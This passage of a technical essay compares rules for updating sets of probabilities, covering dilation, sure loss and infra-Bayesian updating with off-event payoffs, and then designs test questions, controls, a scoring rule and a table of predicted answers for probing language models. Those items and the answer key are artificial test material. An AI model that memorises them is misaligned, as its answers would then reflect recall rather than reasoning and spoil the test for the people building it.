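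The generalized Bayes rule never causes sure loss. The distribution in the set that gives A its highest prior probability must give A at least that probability after at least one possible observation, because its prior is an average of its updated values. The same argument applies in reverse to the lowest prior probability. So the new interval can't always lie below the old one, or always above it.

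Gong and Meng point out that the two ends of each generalized Bayes interval also assume different guards. If A's chance after "B" is 1/2, then it would have been 0 after "C". They call this overfitting, but the criticism seems weaker here than against maximum likelihood. The credal set still pairs each value of d with A's chances after both "B" and "C", so the error arises only if someone treats the two intervals as unrelated.

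Whether sure loss is a decisive objection depends on what a reasoner's interval represents. Gong and Meng think sure loss may be acceptable if the interval is only an estimate of some true probability, since valid confidence intervals can fail to overlap. Sure loss is unacceptable if the interval's ends are prices at which the reasoner will bet.

The generalized Bayes rule also has a weakness, because it can't learn from complete ignorance. If A starts with the interval from 0 to 1, it keeps that interval after any observation that is possible under every distribution in the set. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, red or black in unknown proportion, and someone draws a red ball and puts it back. The generalized Bayes interval for red on the next draw runs from 0.01 to 1, because the first draw rules out only the all-black urn. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the all-red urn, so one draw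 makes the reasoner certain that every ball is red.

Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, defends keeping every distribution. She accepts that this can be called extreme, but thinks a cautious reasoner would reject a distribution only when sure it can't be the true one. Her argument fits the prisoners example well. Hearing "B" is at most twice as likely under one guard as under another. That is weak evidence about the guard, but maximum-likelihood updating treats it as conclusive.

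### The coin and the equal-likelihood condition

In the fair-coin example from the previous section, however, maximum-likelihood updating discards nothing if the toss and the uncertain event Y are independent, because every distribution in the credal set then assigns the report "agree" the same probability of 1/2. The probability of heads dilates to [0.1, 0.9], just as it does under generalized Bayes.

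If the question leaves the relation between the coin and Y open, the members of the set no longer give "agree" the same probability. "Agree" is most probable under a distribution in which heads and Y always occur together, so Y must have the same probability as heads, 0.5. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only that distribution, so heads stays at 0.5, while generalized Bayes gives heads a range of 0 to 1. After "disagree", maximum-likelihood updating again gives heads 0.5.

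A maximum-likelihood reasoner therefore gives the same answer about the coin here as a reasoner with a single distribution, but their answers about Y can differ. Under maximum likelihood, Y's interval shrinks from [0.1, 0.9] to exactly 0.5 after either report. Gong and Meng call this contraction, the opposite of dilation, and find it just as unsettling. If every possible report would eliminate the same values, the reasoner could have eliminated them before hearing one.

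They also describe a reading of the witness's report that makes this answer sensible. In their version, Y is a boxer's victory over a wrestler. The witness might have seen both results and noticed that they matched, or might somehow know that the coin decides the fight. In the second case the boxer's chance is 1/2, because the report describes how the world works and not just what happened. A model that answers 0.5 for the boxer may have understood the report this way.

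As in the coin example, all four rules give the same interval whenever every member of the credal set gives the observation B the same probability c. Maximum-likelihood updating then discards nothing. Dempster's rule divides the largest p(A and B) by c, the geometric rule divides the smallest by c, and generalized Bayes does both. Augustin and Schollmeyer similarly note that the generalized Bayes, Dempster and geometric rules coincide when the possible observations have precise probabilities.

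Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't cover the independent coin. "Heads" and "agree" each have a lower probability of 0.5, and these sum to 1. The lower probability that both hold is 0.05 and the lower probability that at least one holds is 0.55, and these sum to only 0.60. The theorem requires the second sum to be at least as large as the first. The rules still give the same result here because the likelihoods are equal.

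Very small departures from equal likelihood can turn dilation into sure loss under maximum-likelihood updating. Suppose the coin has a 0.51 chance of heads. The probability of "agree" now ranges from 0.492, if Y's chance is 0.1, to 0.508, if it is 0.9. Generalized Bayes gives heads an interval from about 0.10 to 0.90, almost as before. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the value 0.9 for Y after "agree", and the probability of heads rises to 0.90. After "disagree", it keeps only 0.1, and the probability of heads again rises to 0.90.

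In *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?*, Caprio, Chau and Muandet (2025) study what happens when a machine learning system applies the same update to a credal set repeatedly. If the updated set changes continuously with the original, there is at least one set that the update leaves unchanged. Discontinuous rules, which can make the updated set jump, don't guarantee this. They list selecting a single "best" model as one likely cause of discontinuity.

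Disagreement about the observation doesn't guarantee that the rules will differ. If the reasoner observes Y itself, the members disagree widely about how likely that was, but heads stays at 0.5 under every rule because the coin is independent of Y. Nor does disagreement always prevent a maximum-likelihood reasoner from dilating. Gong and Meng give a made-up poll in which some voters skipped questions, so that support for a candidate is anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. Learning which party a voter identifies with gives these intervals, whichever party it is:

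| Rule | Support for the candidate, given the voter's party |
|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes | 17 to 83 percent |
| Maximum likelihood, or Dempster's rule | 29 to 71 percent |
| Geometric rule | 33 to 67 percent |

Generalized Bayes and Dempster's rule both dilate here, while the geometric rule contracts. Gong and Meng prove that whenever Dempster's rule or the geometric rule dilates, the other contracts, provided the capacity satisfies the inequality above and the observation has two possible results.

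### Rules between the extremes

Kovach's partial Bayesian updating replaces the demand for the highest likelihood with a threshold t between 0 and 1. The reasoner keeps a distribution p if

p(B) ≥ t × max q(B), over all q in P,

and conditions the distributions that remain. A threshold of 0 gives generalized Bayes, and a threshold of 1 gives maximum likelihood. Augustin and Schollmeyer discuss the same kind of compromise and credit it to a 2014 paper by Marco Cattaneo. Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, proposes a different one, which shrinks the whole set toward its likeliest members before conditioning.

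In the prisoners problem, a threshold t above 0.5 excludes every value of d below 2t − 1. At t = 0.6, A's interval is 0.17 to 0.5 after either name, which is still dilation. At t = 0.8, the interval is 0.375 to 0.5, which leads to sure loss. The change happens at t = 0.75, so a threshold rule avoids sure loss in this problem only if it is fairly tolerant.

An intermediate threshold can also produce choices that neither extreme would. Suppose a reasoner learns that the ball drawn from Kovach's three-color urn isn't yellow, then uses the worst-case rule to choose between a bet on red and a bet on blue. The reasoner is indifferent under both generalized Bayes, where each color has a lowest probability of 0.25, and maximum likelihood, where each has a probability of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, red's probability ranges from 0.30 to 0.75 while blue's lowest probability is still 0.25, so the reasoner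 prefers red.

Thresholds make learning more gradual, but they also make the result depend on how the evidence arrives. In the earlier urn of 100 red or black balls, with a threshold of 0.5, the interval for red on the next draw is 0.5 to 1 after one red draw. If the reasoner then learns of ten red draws all at once, the interval narrows to about 0.93 to 1. If the reasoner instead updates after each draw, the interval stays at 0.5 to 1, because an urn that is half red meets the threshold every time. Kovach shows that generalized Bayes is the only version of his rule that is sure to avoid such effects.

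His version also lets the threshold vary between observations. This makes it hard to test, since an experimenter could explain many different intervals by choosing a suitable threshold afterward. A fixed threshold would have to fit all of a model's answers.

Suleymanov (2025), in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, proposes a rule that starts with a set of plausible distributions, one of which is the reasoner's best guess. After an observation, the reasoner keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability. From these, the reasoner chooses the one whose conditional probabilities are closest to those of the original best guess, then conditions it on the observation to get a single updated distribution.

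In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, with at least 20 blue and at least 10 green. The best guess is 40 blue and 20 green. If the reasoner learns that a drawn ball isn't green, the mix that makes this most likely is 50 blue and 10 green, so the probability that the ball is blue becomes 5/8. Ordinary conditioning of the best guess would give 4/7. If the reasoner instead learns that the ball isn't red, every plausible mix makes this equally likely, so the reasoner keeps the best guess and gets the ordinary Bayesian answer, 2/3.

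If the best guess for Y is 0.5, this rule leaves the probability for the independent fair coin at 0.5. Someone who follows it takes a set of distributions seriously but never reports a wider interval, so a failure to widen can't show that a reasoner takes only one distribution seriously.

### What the reasoner would otherwise have received

Gilboa and Schmeidler arrived at maximum-likelihood updating by thinking about bets. To compare two bets after observing B, a reasoner can use their preferences from before the observation and give both bets the same payoff in the cases that B rules out. The size of this shared payoff doesn't affect a Bayesian's comparison, but it can change the choice of someone who follows the worst-case rule.

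If the off-event payoff is the best available prize, the result is maximum-likelihood updating, as Pires explains. In the worst case, B is likely, so the reasoner is unlikely to win that prize. If the off-event payoff is the worst prize, the worst case tends to make B unlikely, and the same comparison leads to the geometric rule. Infra-Bayesian updating takes the off-event payoff as an explicit input, and its answer to the prisoners problem depends on that payoff.

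## Infra-Bayesian updating and its dependence on off-event payoffs

An updating rule is dynamically consistent if the plan a reasoner judged best in advance for the case where an event B occurs still looks best once B has occurred. Bayes' rule is dynamically consistent for a single distribution, but the generalized Bayes rule is not for most credal sets. Infra-Bayesian updating restores dynamic consistency by recording what the reasoner would have received if B had not occurred.

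### COPY and REVERSE HEADS

Diffractor and Vanessa show the problem with a small game. An agent sees the result of a fair coin toss, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't know which of two environments it is in. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

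| Plan | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite of what it shows | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The worst-case rule picks the first plan. If the coin then lands heads, an agent that conditions each environment separately still considers both possible, because both assigned heads a probability of 0.5. Saying "heads" would earn 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" would earn 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The lowest reward is 0 either way, so the agent no longer has a reason to keep to its plan. A bonus of 0.01 for saying "heads" would make it switch, even though planning to switch before the toss would have lowered its guaranteed expected reward from 0.5 to about 0.26.

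Diffractor and Vanessa consider only plans that don't randomize, but randomizing doesn't remove the conflict. The best randomized plan says "heads" a quarter of the time after heads and always says "tails" after tails, which guarantees 0.625. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent would rather say "heads" half the time, and that lowers the guarantee to 0.5.

The later self goes wrong by ignoring the rewards it would have earned after tails. Under the first plan, these add 0.5 to the expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. With these included, saying "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. Saying "tails" has the better worst case, so the agent says "tails" as planned.

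If the agent had foolishly planned to say "heads" after tails, the tails case would add 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" after heads would then be better, because its lowest value would be 0.25, compared with 0 for saying "tails". The best answer after heads therefore depends on what the agent would have said after tails.

### A measure paired with a constant

Infra-Bayesian updating replaces each distribution in the credal set with a pair. The first part is a measure, which is like a distribution except that its total weight needn't be 1. When the reasoner observes B, it deletes the weight on outcomes outside B and doesn't scale up the rest. A distribution that gave B a probability of 0.5 keeps a weight of 0.5, and one that gave B 0.01 keeps 0.01. The generalized Bayes rule would scale both up to 1, erasing the difference in how well they predicted B.

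The second part is a constant, equal to the expected payoff from the outcomes that the reasoner deleted. Without it, a distribution could look like the worst case only because it gave B a low probability. Suppose the payoff is 0.6 whether or not B occurs. The two measures alone would contribute 0.3 and 0.006, but adding their constants, 0.3 and 0.594, brings both totals to 0.6.

Let h(f) be the worst-case expectation of a payoff f, meaning the lowest value, over all the pairs, of the expectation of f under the measure plus the constant. Before any observation, a credal set has constants of 0 and weights of 1, so h(f) is just the lowest expected payoff. Now let f be the payoff if B occurs and g the off-event payoff, with all payoffs between 0 and 1. The value of f after observing B is:

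[h(f on B, g off B) − h(0 on B, g off B)] / [h(1 on B, g off B) − h(0 on B, g off B)]

The subtraction removes the value the reasoner can count on even if the payoff on B is 0, and the division makes a payoff of 1 on B worth 1. The amounts subtracted and divided by do not depend on f, so the rule ranks payoffs on B exactly as the reasoner ranked the corresponding complete plans beforehand, which makes it dynamically consistent. In the coin game, if g comes from the first plan, the rule values "tails" at (0.5 − 0.25)/(0.75 − 0.25) = 0.5 and "heads" at 0.

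For a single distribution, g adds the same amount to every term and cancels out, leaving Bayes' rule. The update fails if the denominator is 0, which happens when the worst case is the same whether the payoff on B is 0 or 1. This is the counterpart of conditioning on an event with probability 0. As long as g stays the same, updating on two observations in turn gives the same result as updating on both at once, unlike with the threshold rules in the previous section.

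*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes a working version of this update. Its payoff function covers entire histories of actions and observations, including the branches that an observation rules out. g comes from what the agent would have earned on those branches, so it isn't an arbitrary extra assumption.

### Off-event payoffs of 0 and 1

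Under this rule, the lower probability of A after B is the value of a ticket that pays 1 if A is true and 0 otherwise. The upper probability is 1 minus the value of a ticket that pays 1 if A is false and 0 otherwise.

If g is 0, the terms for the ticket on A are:

- h(ticket on B, 0 off B) = min p(A and B)
- h(0 on B, 0 off B) = 0
- h(1 on B, 0 off B) = min p(B)

The lower probability of A is therefore min p(A and B) / min p(B), which is the geometric rule. The same steps for the opposite ticket give an upper probability of 1 − min p(not-A and B) / min p(B).

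If g is 1, the ticket fails to pay only when B occurs and A is false:

- h(ticket on B, 1 off B) = 1 − max p(not-A and B)
- h(0 on B, 1 off B) = 1 − max p(B)
- h(1 on B, 1 off B) = 1

The lower probability is now 1 − max p(not-A and B) / max p(B), and the upper probability is max p(A and B) / max p(B). This is Dempster's rule, which differs from maximum-likelihood updating for some credal sets, such as the one for Kovach's three-color urn.

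A constant off-event payoff between 0 and 1 can give a narrower interval than either 0 or 1 does. For the same urn, a payoff of 0.7 gives red an interval from 0.60 to 0.64.

The choice of g, the off-event payoff, can also affect whether dilation occurs. In Gong and Meng's made-up poll, an infra-Bayesian reasoner who learns a voter's party would narrow the interval for the candidate's support if g is 0, as the geometric rule does, and widen it if g is 1, as Dempster's rule does.

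### Earlier rules of the same kind

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's family of rules, the off-event payoff is fixed by convention, for example as the best prize. Infra-Bayesian updating can instead use the payoff the reasoner would have received if the event had not occurred, which may vary between situations.

The generalized Bayes rule can also be described in terms of off-event payoffs. Pires derives it from a condition that links choices before and after B. If the reasoner is indifferent after B between a bet and a sure payment y, then before B the reasoner must be indifferent between y for certain and a plan that gives the bet if B occurs and y if it doesn't. In effect, the rule uses a different off-event payoff for each bet, equal to the bet's own value after B.

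*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) shows how fixed updating rules can lead a reasoner to abandon its earlier plan. In the paper's example, an urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow, and the probability of red lies between 1/4 and 5/12. The reasoner learns whether a drawn ball is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on black or red to win 1. In one version a yellow ball pays nothing, and in the other it pays 1 regardless of the bet.

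| | Yellow pays 0 | Yellow pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected payoff of planning to bet on black | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Lowest expected payoff of planning to bet on red | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Black given "not yellow", generalized Bayes | 0.44 to 0.57 | 0.44 to 0.57 |
| Black given "not yellow", maximum likelihood | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Black given "not yellow", infra-Bayesian | 0.57 | 0.44 |

The best plan is to bet on black in the first version and red in the second. Under the generalized Bayes rule, the lowest probability is 0.44 for black and 0.43 for red, so the reasoner bets on black in both versions and departs from the plan in the second. A maximum-likelihood reasoner bets on red in both and departs from the plan in the first. The infra-Bayesian reasoner follows the plan in both versions because the probability it assigns to black changes with the payoff for yellow.

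Hanany and Klibanoff trace this way of ranking bets to a 1992 paper by Mark Machina and David Schmeidler. They also prove that no updating rule can always preserve the earlier ranking of the available plans if it leaves the reasoner with an ordinary credal set on B and the worst-case rule. This is why infra-Bayesian updating needs the constants.

Their own solution keeps credal sets but weakens the consistency requirement, so that only the chosen plan has to remain the best one. The updated set then depends on the available options. In the urn example, the widest range it can give black is 0.50 to 0.57 when yellow pays nothing and 0.44 to 0.50 when yellow pays 1. If the reasoner can also choose a payment of about 0.53 for any ball that isn't yellow, these ranges become 0.53 to 0.57 and 0.44 to 0.47. They no longer overlap, so no single interval works for both versions, even under the weaker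 requirement.

Cheng describes the general conflict between consequentialism and dynamic consistency. Consequentialism, in this literature, means that after learning B, only the payoffs within B matter. For people who are sensitive to this kind of uncertainty, no updating rule can satisfy both unless the credal set is rectangular. A rectangular set contains every combination of one member's probabilities given B, another member's probabilities given not-B, and a third member's probability for B.

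A rectangular set can't dilate over that partition. Rectangularity requires the set to include a member that gives A its lowest updated probability after every possible observation. If the set dilated, those updated probabilities would all lie below the set's original lower bound for A. The member's prior probability for A is an average of them, so it would also lie below that bound, which is impossible. Dilation therefore occurs only in sets where the generalized Bayes rule can make an agent abandon its earlier plan.

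### The three prisoners

In the three prisoners problem, the guard has an unknown probability d of naming B when A will go free. Suppose a bettor hears "B" and will receive a if A goes free or b if C does. If the guard had named C, the bettor would have received a constant c. For a given d, the expected payoff of the whole arrangement is:

[a × d + b + c × (2 − d)] / 3

Raising d replaces some chance of receiving c with the same chance of receiving a. The worst value of d is therefore 0 if a is greater than c, and 1 if a is less than c. In both cases the worst-case expectation is [b + c + min(a, c)] / 3. It equals c/3 if "B" pays nothing and (1 + 2c)/3 if "B" pays 1, so the updating rule gives:

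value after "B" = [b + min(a, c)] / (1 + c)

A ticket on A's release has a = 1 and b = 0, so the lower probability of A's release is c/(1 + c). A ticket on C's release is worth 1/(1 + c), and subtracting this from 1 gives the upper probability of A's release, which is also c/(1 + c). The infra-Bayesian reasoner therefore assigns an exact probability to A's release. This probability rises from 0 to 1/2 as c goes from 0 to 1, covering the whole generalized Bayes interval. When c is 1/2, the probability is 1/3, the textbook answer for an indifferent guard.

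The reasoner is still imprecise even though it gives an exact probability, as the formula for other payoffs shows. When c is 1/2, a ticket that pays 1 if A goes free is worth 1/3, and so is a ticket that pays only 0.5, because min(a, c) equals c whenever a is at least c. Neither a single distribution nor a credal set could produce this result, because with either one, halving every payoff would halve the lowest expectation.

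The imprecision also shows up in prices. Suppose that after hearing "B", with c still at 1/2, the bettor can exchange a ticket for a sure payment. A ticket that pays 1 on A's release is worth the same as a sure 0.25, and one that pays 1 on C's release is worth the same as a sure 0.50. As betting prices, these give A an interval from 0.25 to 0.50. A's ticket has a value of 1/3 under this update, but its price is 0.25 because a sure 0.25 also has a value of 1/3. An experimenter who asked only for A's probability would see a precise reasoner and miss the interval in the prices.

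If c is 1, the probability of A's release is 1/2 after either name. In the previous section, these probabilities led a maximum-likelihood reasoner to lose five cents by paying $0.60 for a ticket on A's death and then $0.45 for one on A's release. An infra-Bayesian reasoner who takes g from its best plan avoids this loss. The first ticket has an expected profit of about $0.07 however the guard behaves. If the reasoner also bought the second ticket after "B" but not after "C", the worst case would be an expected loss of about $0.08, so it declines. This protection depends on using the real off-event payoffs, so a reasoner who always set c to 1 would not have it.

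### The fair coin

The result is different in the coin example, where the independent event Y has a probability p between 0.1 and 0.9. Every distribution in the credal set gives "agree" a probability of 0.5, so a constant off-event payoff c adds c/2 to every expected payoff and cancels out. A ticket on heads is worth the lowest possible p, 0.1, and a ticket on tails is also worth 0.1. Heads therefore has the interval from 0.1 to 0.9 for any c, as it does under the generalized Bayes rule.

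Now suppose the reasoner would have held the same ticket on heads if the witness had reported "disagree". The off-event payoff is then 1 if the coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails. The terms for a ticket on heads after "agree" are:

- h(ticket on heads, g off B) = p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 0.5, whatever p is
- h(0 on B, g off B) = min (1 − p)/2 = 0.05
- h(1 on B, g off B) = min [0.5 + (1 − p)/2] = 0.55

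The lower probability of heads is (0.5 − 0.05)/(0.55 − 0.05) = 0.9. With a ticket on tails after "agree", the whole arrangement has a worst-case expectation of 0.1, so the ticket's value is (0.1 − 0.05)/0.5 = 0.1. The upper probability of heads is therefore 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, the same as the lower.

This time the event probabilities are enough to value any bet on the coin. A payoff of x for heads and y for tails is worth 0.9x + 0.1y, as it would be to someone with a single distribution. By the same calculation, heads also gets 0.9 after "disagree". If the reasoner would have held a ticket on tails instead, heads would get exactly 0.1 after either report.

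A value of 0.9 after either report makes more sense as a guide to keeping a plan than as a belief about a fair coin, where it seems absurd. Suppose the reasoner will hear the report and then choose between a ticket that pays $1 on heads and a sure $0.40. In advance, planning to take the ticket after either report is worth $0.50, more than the sure payment. But under the generalized Bayes rule, the ticket's value falls to $0.10 after either report, so the reasoner takes the $0.40. An infra-Bayesian reasoner who planned to take the ticket in both cases still prefers it after hearing the report.

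Every case of dilation allows a trap like this. Each new lower bound is below the old one, so an experimenter can offer a sure payment between the old bound and the highest new one. A reasoner that follows the generalized Bayes rule and the worst-case rule will plan to bet on the event, then take the payment instead, whatever it observes.

Dynamic consistency doesn't guarantee a good plan. Suppose the reasoner had planned to take the $0.40 after "disagree". The off-event payoff would then be constant and the ticket would be worth $0.10 after "agree", so taking the $0.40 would be better there too. Each choice is reasonable given the other, even though taking the ticket in both cases would have been better from the start.

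### No single interval to report

The table below compares the results for heads and for A's release. The last two rows are for a reasoner who would have held a ticket on or against the same event if the other report had come.

| Off-event payoff | Heads, after "agree" | A's release, after "B" |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 |
| Constant 1/2 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 1/3 |
| Constant 1 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 1/2 |
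| Ticket on the same event | 0.9 | 1/2 |
| Ticket against the same event | 0.1 | 0 |

An infra-Bayesian reasoner who hears "B" and is asked for A's chance of release can't give a single interval until g, the off-event payoff, is specified. A question that doesn't mention payoffs leaves g open, and setting it to 0 would be a substantive assumption. The coin case is easier to interpret because every constant g gives the same interval, but a bet that continues after "disagree" can still remove the dilation.

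The reasoner might ignore payoffs, scale each stored measure back up to a distribution, and report the generalized Bayes interval. This works in the prisoners problem if c is strictly between 0 and 1, because the pairs for both extreme guards remain in the set and give A chances of 0 and 1/2.

It may not work for the coin when g is a ticket on heads. The distribution with p = 0.9 then determines the worst case for every payoff between 0 and 1, so the others have no effect on any choice. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents* notes that an implementation needs to track only the extreme points that can determine the worst case. An agent that saved memory this way would keep only p = 0.9 and could not recover the rest of the interval.

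### Should unrealized cases matter?

The obvious objection is that cases that didn't happen shouldn't affect what someone believes now. If the guard named B, the money a bettor would have received if the guard had named C has no bearing on whether A will go free. Pires builds this view into her axioms, which require preferences after B to ignore payoffs outside B. One reader of Diffractor and Vanessa's work similarly asked why, in the coin game, the earlier self should be right and the indifferent later self wrong.

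Vanessa Kosoy, who originated most of the theory, replied that the same question applies to Bayes' rule. If priors are subjective, nothing obliges people to keep their present beliefs in line with their past ones. But it is still worth asking which updating rule follows if an earlier self can make later selves act well by the earlier self's standards. The result is Bayes' rule for a single distribution and the new rule for infra-Bayesian beliefs.

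Kosoy added that performance guarantees in learning theory are defined relative to the prior, so an algorithm designed to meet them should stay consistent with it. Kosoy made an exception for cases where an earlier self has reason to trust the later self's reasoning more than its own, for instance because the later self has run more computations.

Practical arguments support Kosoy's side. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that without dynamic consistency, a reasoner may prefer not to receive free information. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which Diffractor and Kosoy now recommend over their own introduction, uses credal sets until its final part, then introduces more general objects to handle problems such as counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin and asks for money if it lands one way. If it lands the other way, the predictor pays only people who would have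 handed over the money. Someone who considers only the outcome that occurred refuses to pay, and does worse on average over repeated tosses.

The reply seems convincing about choices but less convincing about beliefs. With a single distribution, Bayes' rule satisfies both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, so its success doesn't show which to keep when they conflict. Cheng keeps consequentialism and notes that people in experiments commonly violate dynamic consistency.

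The infra-Bayesian result is also hard to interpret as a degree of belief. The denominator in the updating rule measures how much the payoff on B can change the worst case, so it depends on both how likely B was and how much is at stake. A reasoner could therefore use infra-Bayesian updating to decide what to do, and still give the generalized Bayes interval when asked only how likely an event is.

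## Test questions and what each kind of reasoner would answer

In the coin example, every member of the credal set assigns the same probability to the witness's report, so generalized Bayes and maximum-likelihood updating both widen the interval for heads. This makes the example useful for testing whether a model holds a set of probabilities at all. In the three prisoners problem, the members assign different probabilities to the guard's answer, so the two rules give different results. This problem is therefore better for testing which rule a model uses.

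Both examples need new stories because the prisoners problem and its game-show version are famous, and a model could repeat a textbook answer without updating any beliefs.

### The coin question

An experimenter could put the coin example like this:

> A machine lights a lamp once a day, either green or amber. The chance of green is fixed and somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9, and nobody knows anything more about it. Each day, an inspector throws a tile once that has one glazed side and one rough side. It lands glazed side up with a chance of exactly 0.5, whichever color the lamp is. The inspector then looks at the lamp and truthfully reports "match" if the result is glazed and green or rough and amber, and "differ" otherwise. Today the inspector reported "match". Give the lowest and the highest probability you would accept for today's tile having landed glazed side up. If you would accept only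 one number, give it twice.

For the baseline, the experimenter replaces the last sentence of the second paragraph with "Today's report has not arrived yet." Without the final sentence of the prompt, the request for two numbers pushes a model toward giving a range.

Gong and Meng, following the statistician Glenn Shafer, argue that an update needs a protocol, which states what the reasoner could have learned as well as what it did learn. The inspector's two words provide that protocol. Without it, a reader might take "match" to mean that the tile controls the lamp, and there would be no partition to test.

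The prompt also states independence as a pair of frequencies. Pedersen and Wheeler stress that imprecise probabilities have more than one concept of independence, so the word alone could mislead. The prompt must also make clear that the tile is independent of the lamp, not of the report.

When a question allows it, people assume connections that it doesn't state. Wada and Kato (2024), in *An Experiment for Dilation Property in Ambiguity*, asked 66 students to price bets on an urn of 40 blue and white balls in unknown proportions. The students first priced a bet on a single draw. They then imagined that the first ball was blue, or white, and had been returned to the urn, and priced a bet on a second draw. The theory predicts that people who dislike unknown odds will lower their price whichever color comes first. Overall, the students raised their prices.

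Thirty students gave the same price after either color, and 18 of them fitted the theory. The other 36 gave different prices, and only 9 of them fitted it. These 36 seemed to expect one draw to affect the odds of the next. They had some reason to, because both draws came from the same urn and the first was evidence about its contents. The tile question avoids this problem because neither report is evidence about the lamp's chance.

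A useful companion question has two fair tiles that may be linked in some unknown way. This is the earlier case of two linked coin tosses, which *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities* (Caprio and Seidenfeld, 2023) also uses to illustrate dilation. The tile prompt has to specify that the link is unknown, whereas the lamp prompt has to rule out a link.

### The prisoner question

The same puzzle works with ferries:

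> Each morning, a fair draw picks one of three ferries, the Arden, the Brill or the Corran, to carry the mail. The harbor clerk knows the result, and the captain of the Arden asks the clerk to name one of the other two ferries that isn't carrying the mail. The clerk always truthfully names exactly one. If the Arden has the mail, the clerk can name either of the others, and names the Brill with a fixed chance between 0 and 1. Nobody knows anything more about that chance, and the draw doesn't depend on it. Today the clerk named the Brill. What are the lowest and highest probabilities you would accept for the Arden carrying the mail today? If you would accept only one number, give it twice.

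The experimenter can test for infra-Bayesian updating by adding a bet that pays the captain ten coins if the Arden has the mail, and stating what the captain would have received if the clerk had named the Corran. Changing the second amount from zero to ten coins should change an infra-Bayesian's answer but no other reasoner's.

The maximum-likelihood answer is exactly 1/2, the same answer someone would get by simply crossing out the Brill and splitting the probability between the two remaining ferries. Limiting the clerk's chance to between 0.2 and 0.8 makes the two methods give different answers. Crossing out still gives 1/2, maximum likelihood gives 0.44, and generalized Bayes gives 0.17 to 0.44.

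A model might also repeat the answer of 1/3 from the textbook puzzle. To test for this, the draw can give the Arden a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/4. If the clerk picks at random, the Arden's probability stays at 1/2, while generalized Bayes gives a range from 0 to 2/3. An answer of 1/3 would then suggest that the model is repeating the textbook answer.

### Controls

A model might widen its interval because the story is long, because the word "nobody knows" appears in it, or because any new information makes it more cautious. Three changes to the tile story check for this:

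- **Known chance.** The machine lights green with a chance of exactly 0.7. Every reasoner in this comparison should then give a single number, 0.7 after "match" and 0.3 after "differ". A model that answers 0.5 both times hasn't worked out what the report implies, so its answers to the main question mean little.
- **Irrelevant report.** The inspector compares the lamp with a second fair tile, and the question is still about the first. The unknown chance and the words "match" and "differ" all remain, but the first tile should stay at 0.5.
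- **Narrowing evidence.** The question is now about the lamp. A light meter that names the right color 99 times in 100, whichever color is lit, reads "green". Under generalized Bayes, the interval for green goes from 0.1 to 0.9 before the reading to 0.92 to 1.00 after it. If the meter reads "amber", the interval becomes 0.00 to 0.08.

Watching the lamp for several days wouldn't work as the narrowing control for a reasoner who conditions every distribution. If every distribution treats the days as independent, one day's color doesn't change the probability that any of them gives to green on the next. Hibshman and Weninger call this problem belief inertia. A lamp chance of 0 to 1 wouldn't work either, because generalized Bayes can't learn from complete ignorance.

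Caprio and Seidenfeld also prove that if an experiment has finitely many possible results, generalized Bayes can't place the new interval inside the old one after every result. The light meter case is consistent with this, since its narrow intervals lie at the far ends of the scale, partly or wholly outside the old interval. A model whose interval shrank toward the middle after every possible report would not be following generalized Bayes.

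The model could also answer the tile question correctly by copying, because the correct answer, 0.1 to 0.9, appears in the prompt. Using a lamp chance between 0.2 and 0.7 fixes this. The correct answer after "match" is then 0.2 to 0.7, but after "differ" it is 0.3 to 0.8, which the model has to work out.

### Scoring

Dilation must occur for every member of the partition, so the experimenter has to ask about "match" and "differ" separately. The baseline question and these two questions should each have their own conversation. If the model's earlier answer is in the conversation, the model may change it just because it was asked again, and if both reports are there, it has to deal with a contradiction. Since a model's answers vary from run to run, the experimenter should repeat each conversation many times and take the median of each endpoint.

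For an event A and possible observations B, the score is the smallest outward movement of either endpoint after any observation:

score = min over B of min[ lower(A) − lower(A given B), upper(A given B) − upper(A) ]

A positive score means that the interval dilated. A reasoner who follows generalized Bayes scores 0.4 on the tile question. Suppose a model starts at exactly 0.5, then states 0.2 to 0.8 after "match" and 0.45 to 0.60 after "differ". It scores only 0.05, because the lower end moved only from 0.5 to 0.45 after "differ", even though the average width of the two intervals is 0.375. The score also isn't positive for Nielsen and Stewart's counterexample, in which both intervals are wider than the original but one doesn't contain it.

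The experimenter can then subtract the irrelevant-report control's score. The smallest of several noisy numbers tends to be too low, so this type of error makes dilation harder to find and doesn't create false evidence of it.

### Predicted answers

Before any report, every reasoner assigns a probability of 0.5 to the tile and 1/3 to Arden. Each reasoner then gives the same answer after "match" as after "differ", and the same after "Brill" as after "Corran".

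| Reasoner | Tile landed glazed side up | Arden has the mail |
|---|---|---|
| Point-valued Bayesian | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Second-order Bayesian, own probability | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Second-order Bayesian, 95 percent range for the chance | 0.12 to 0.88 | 0.04 to 0.50 |
| Generalized Bayes | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 to 1/2 |
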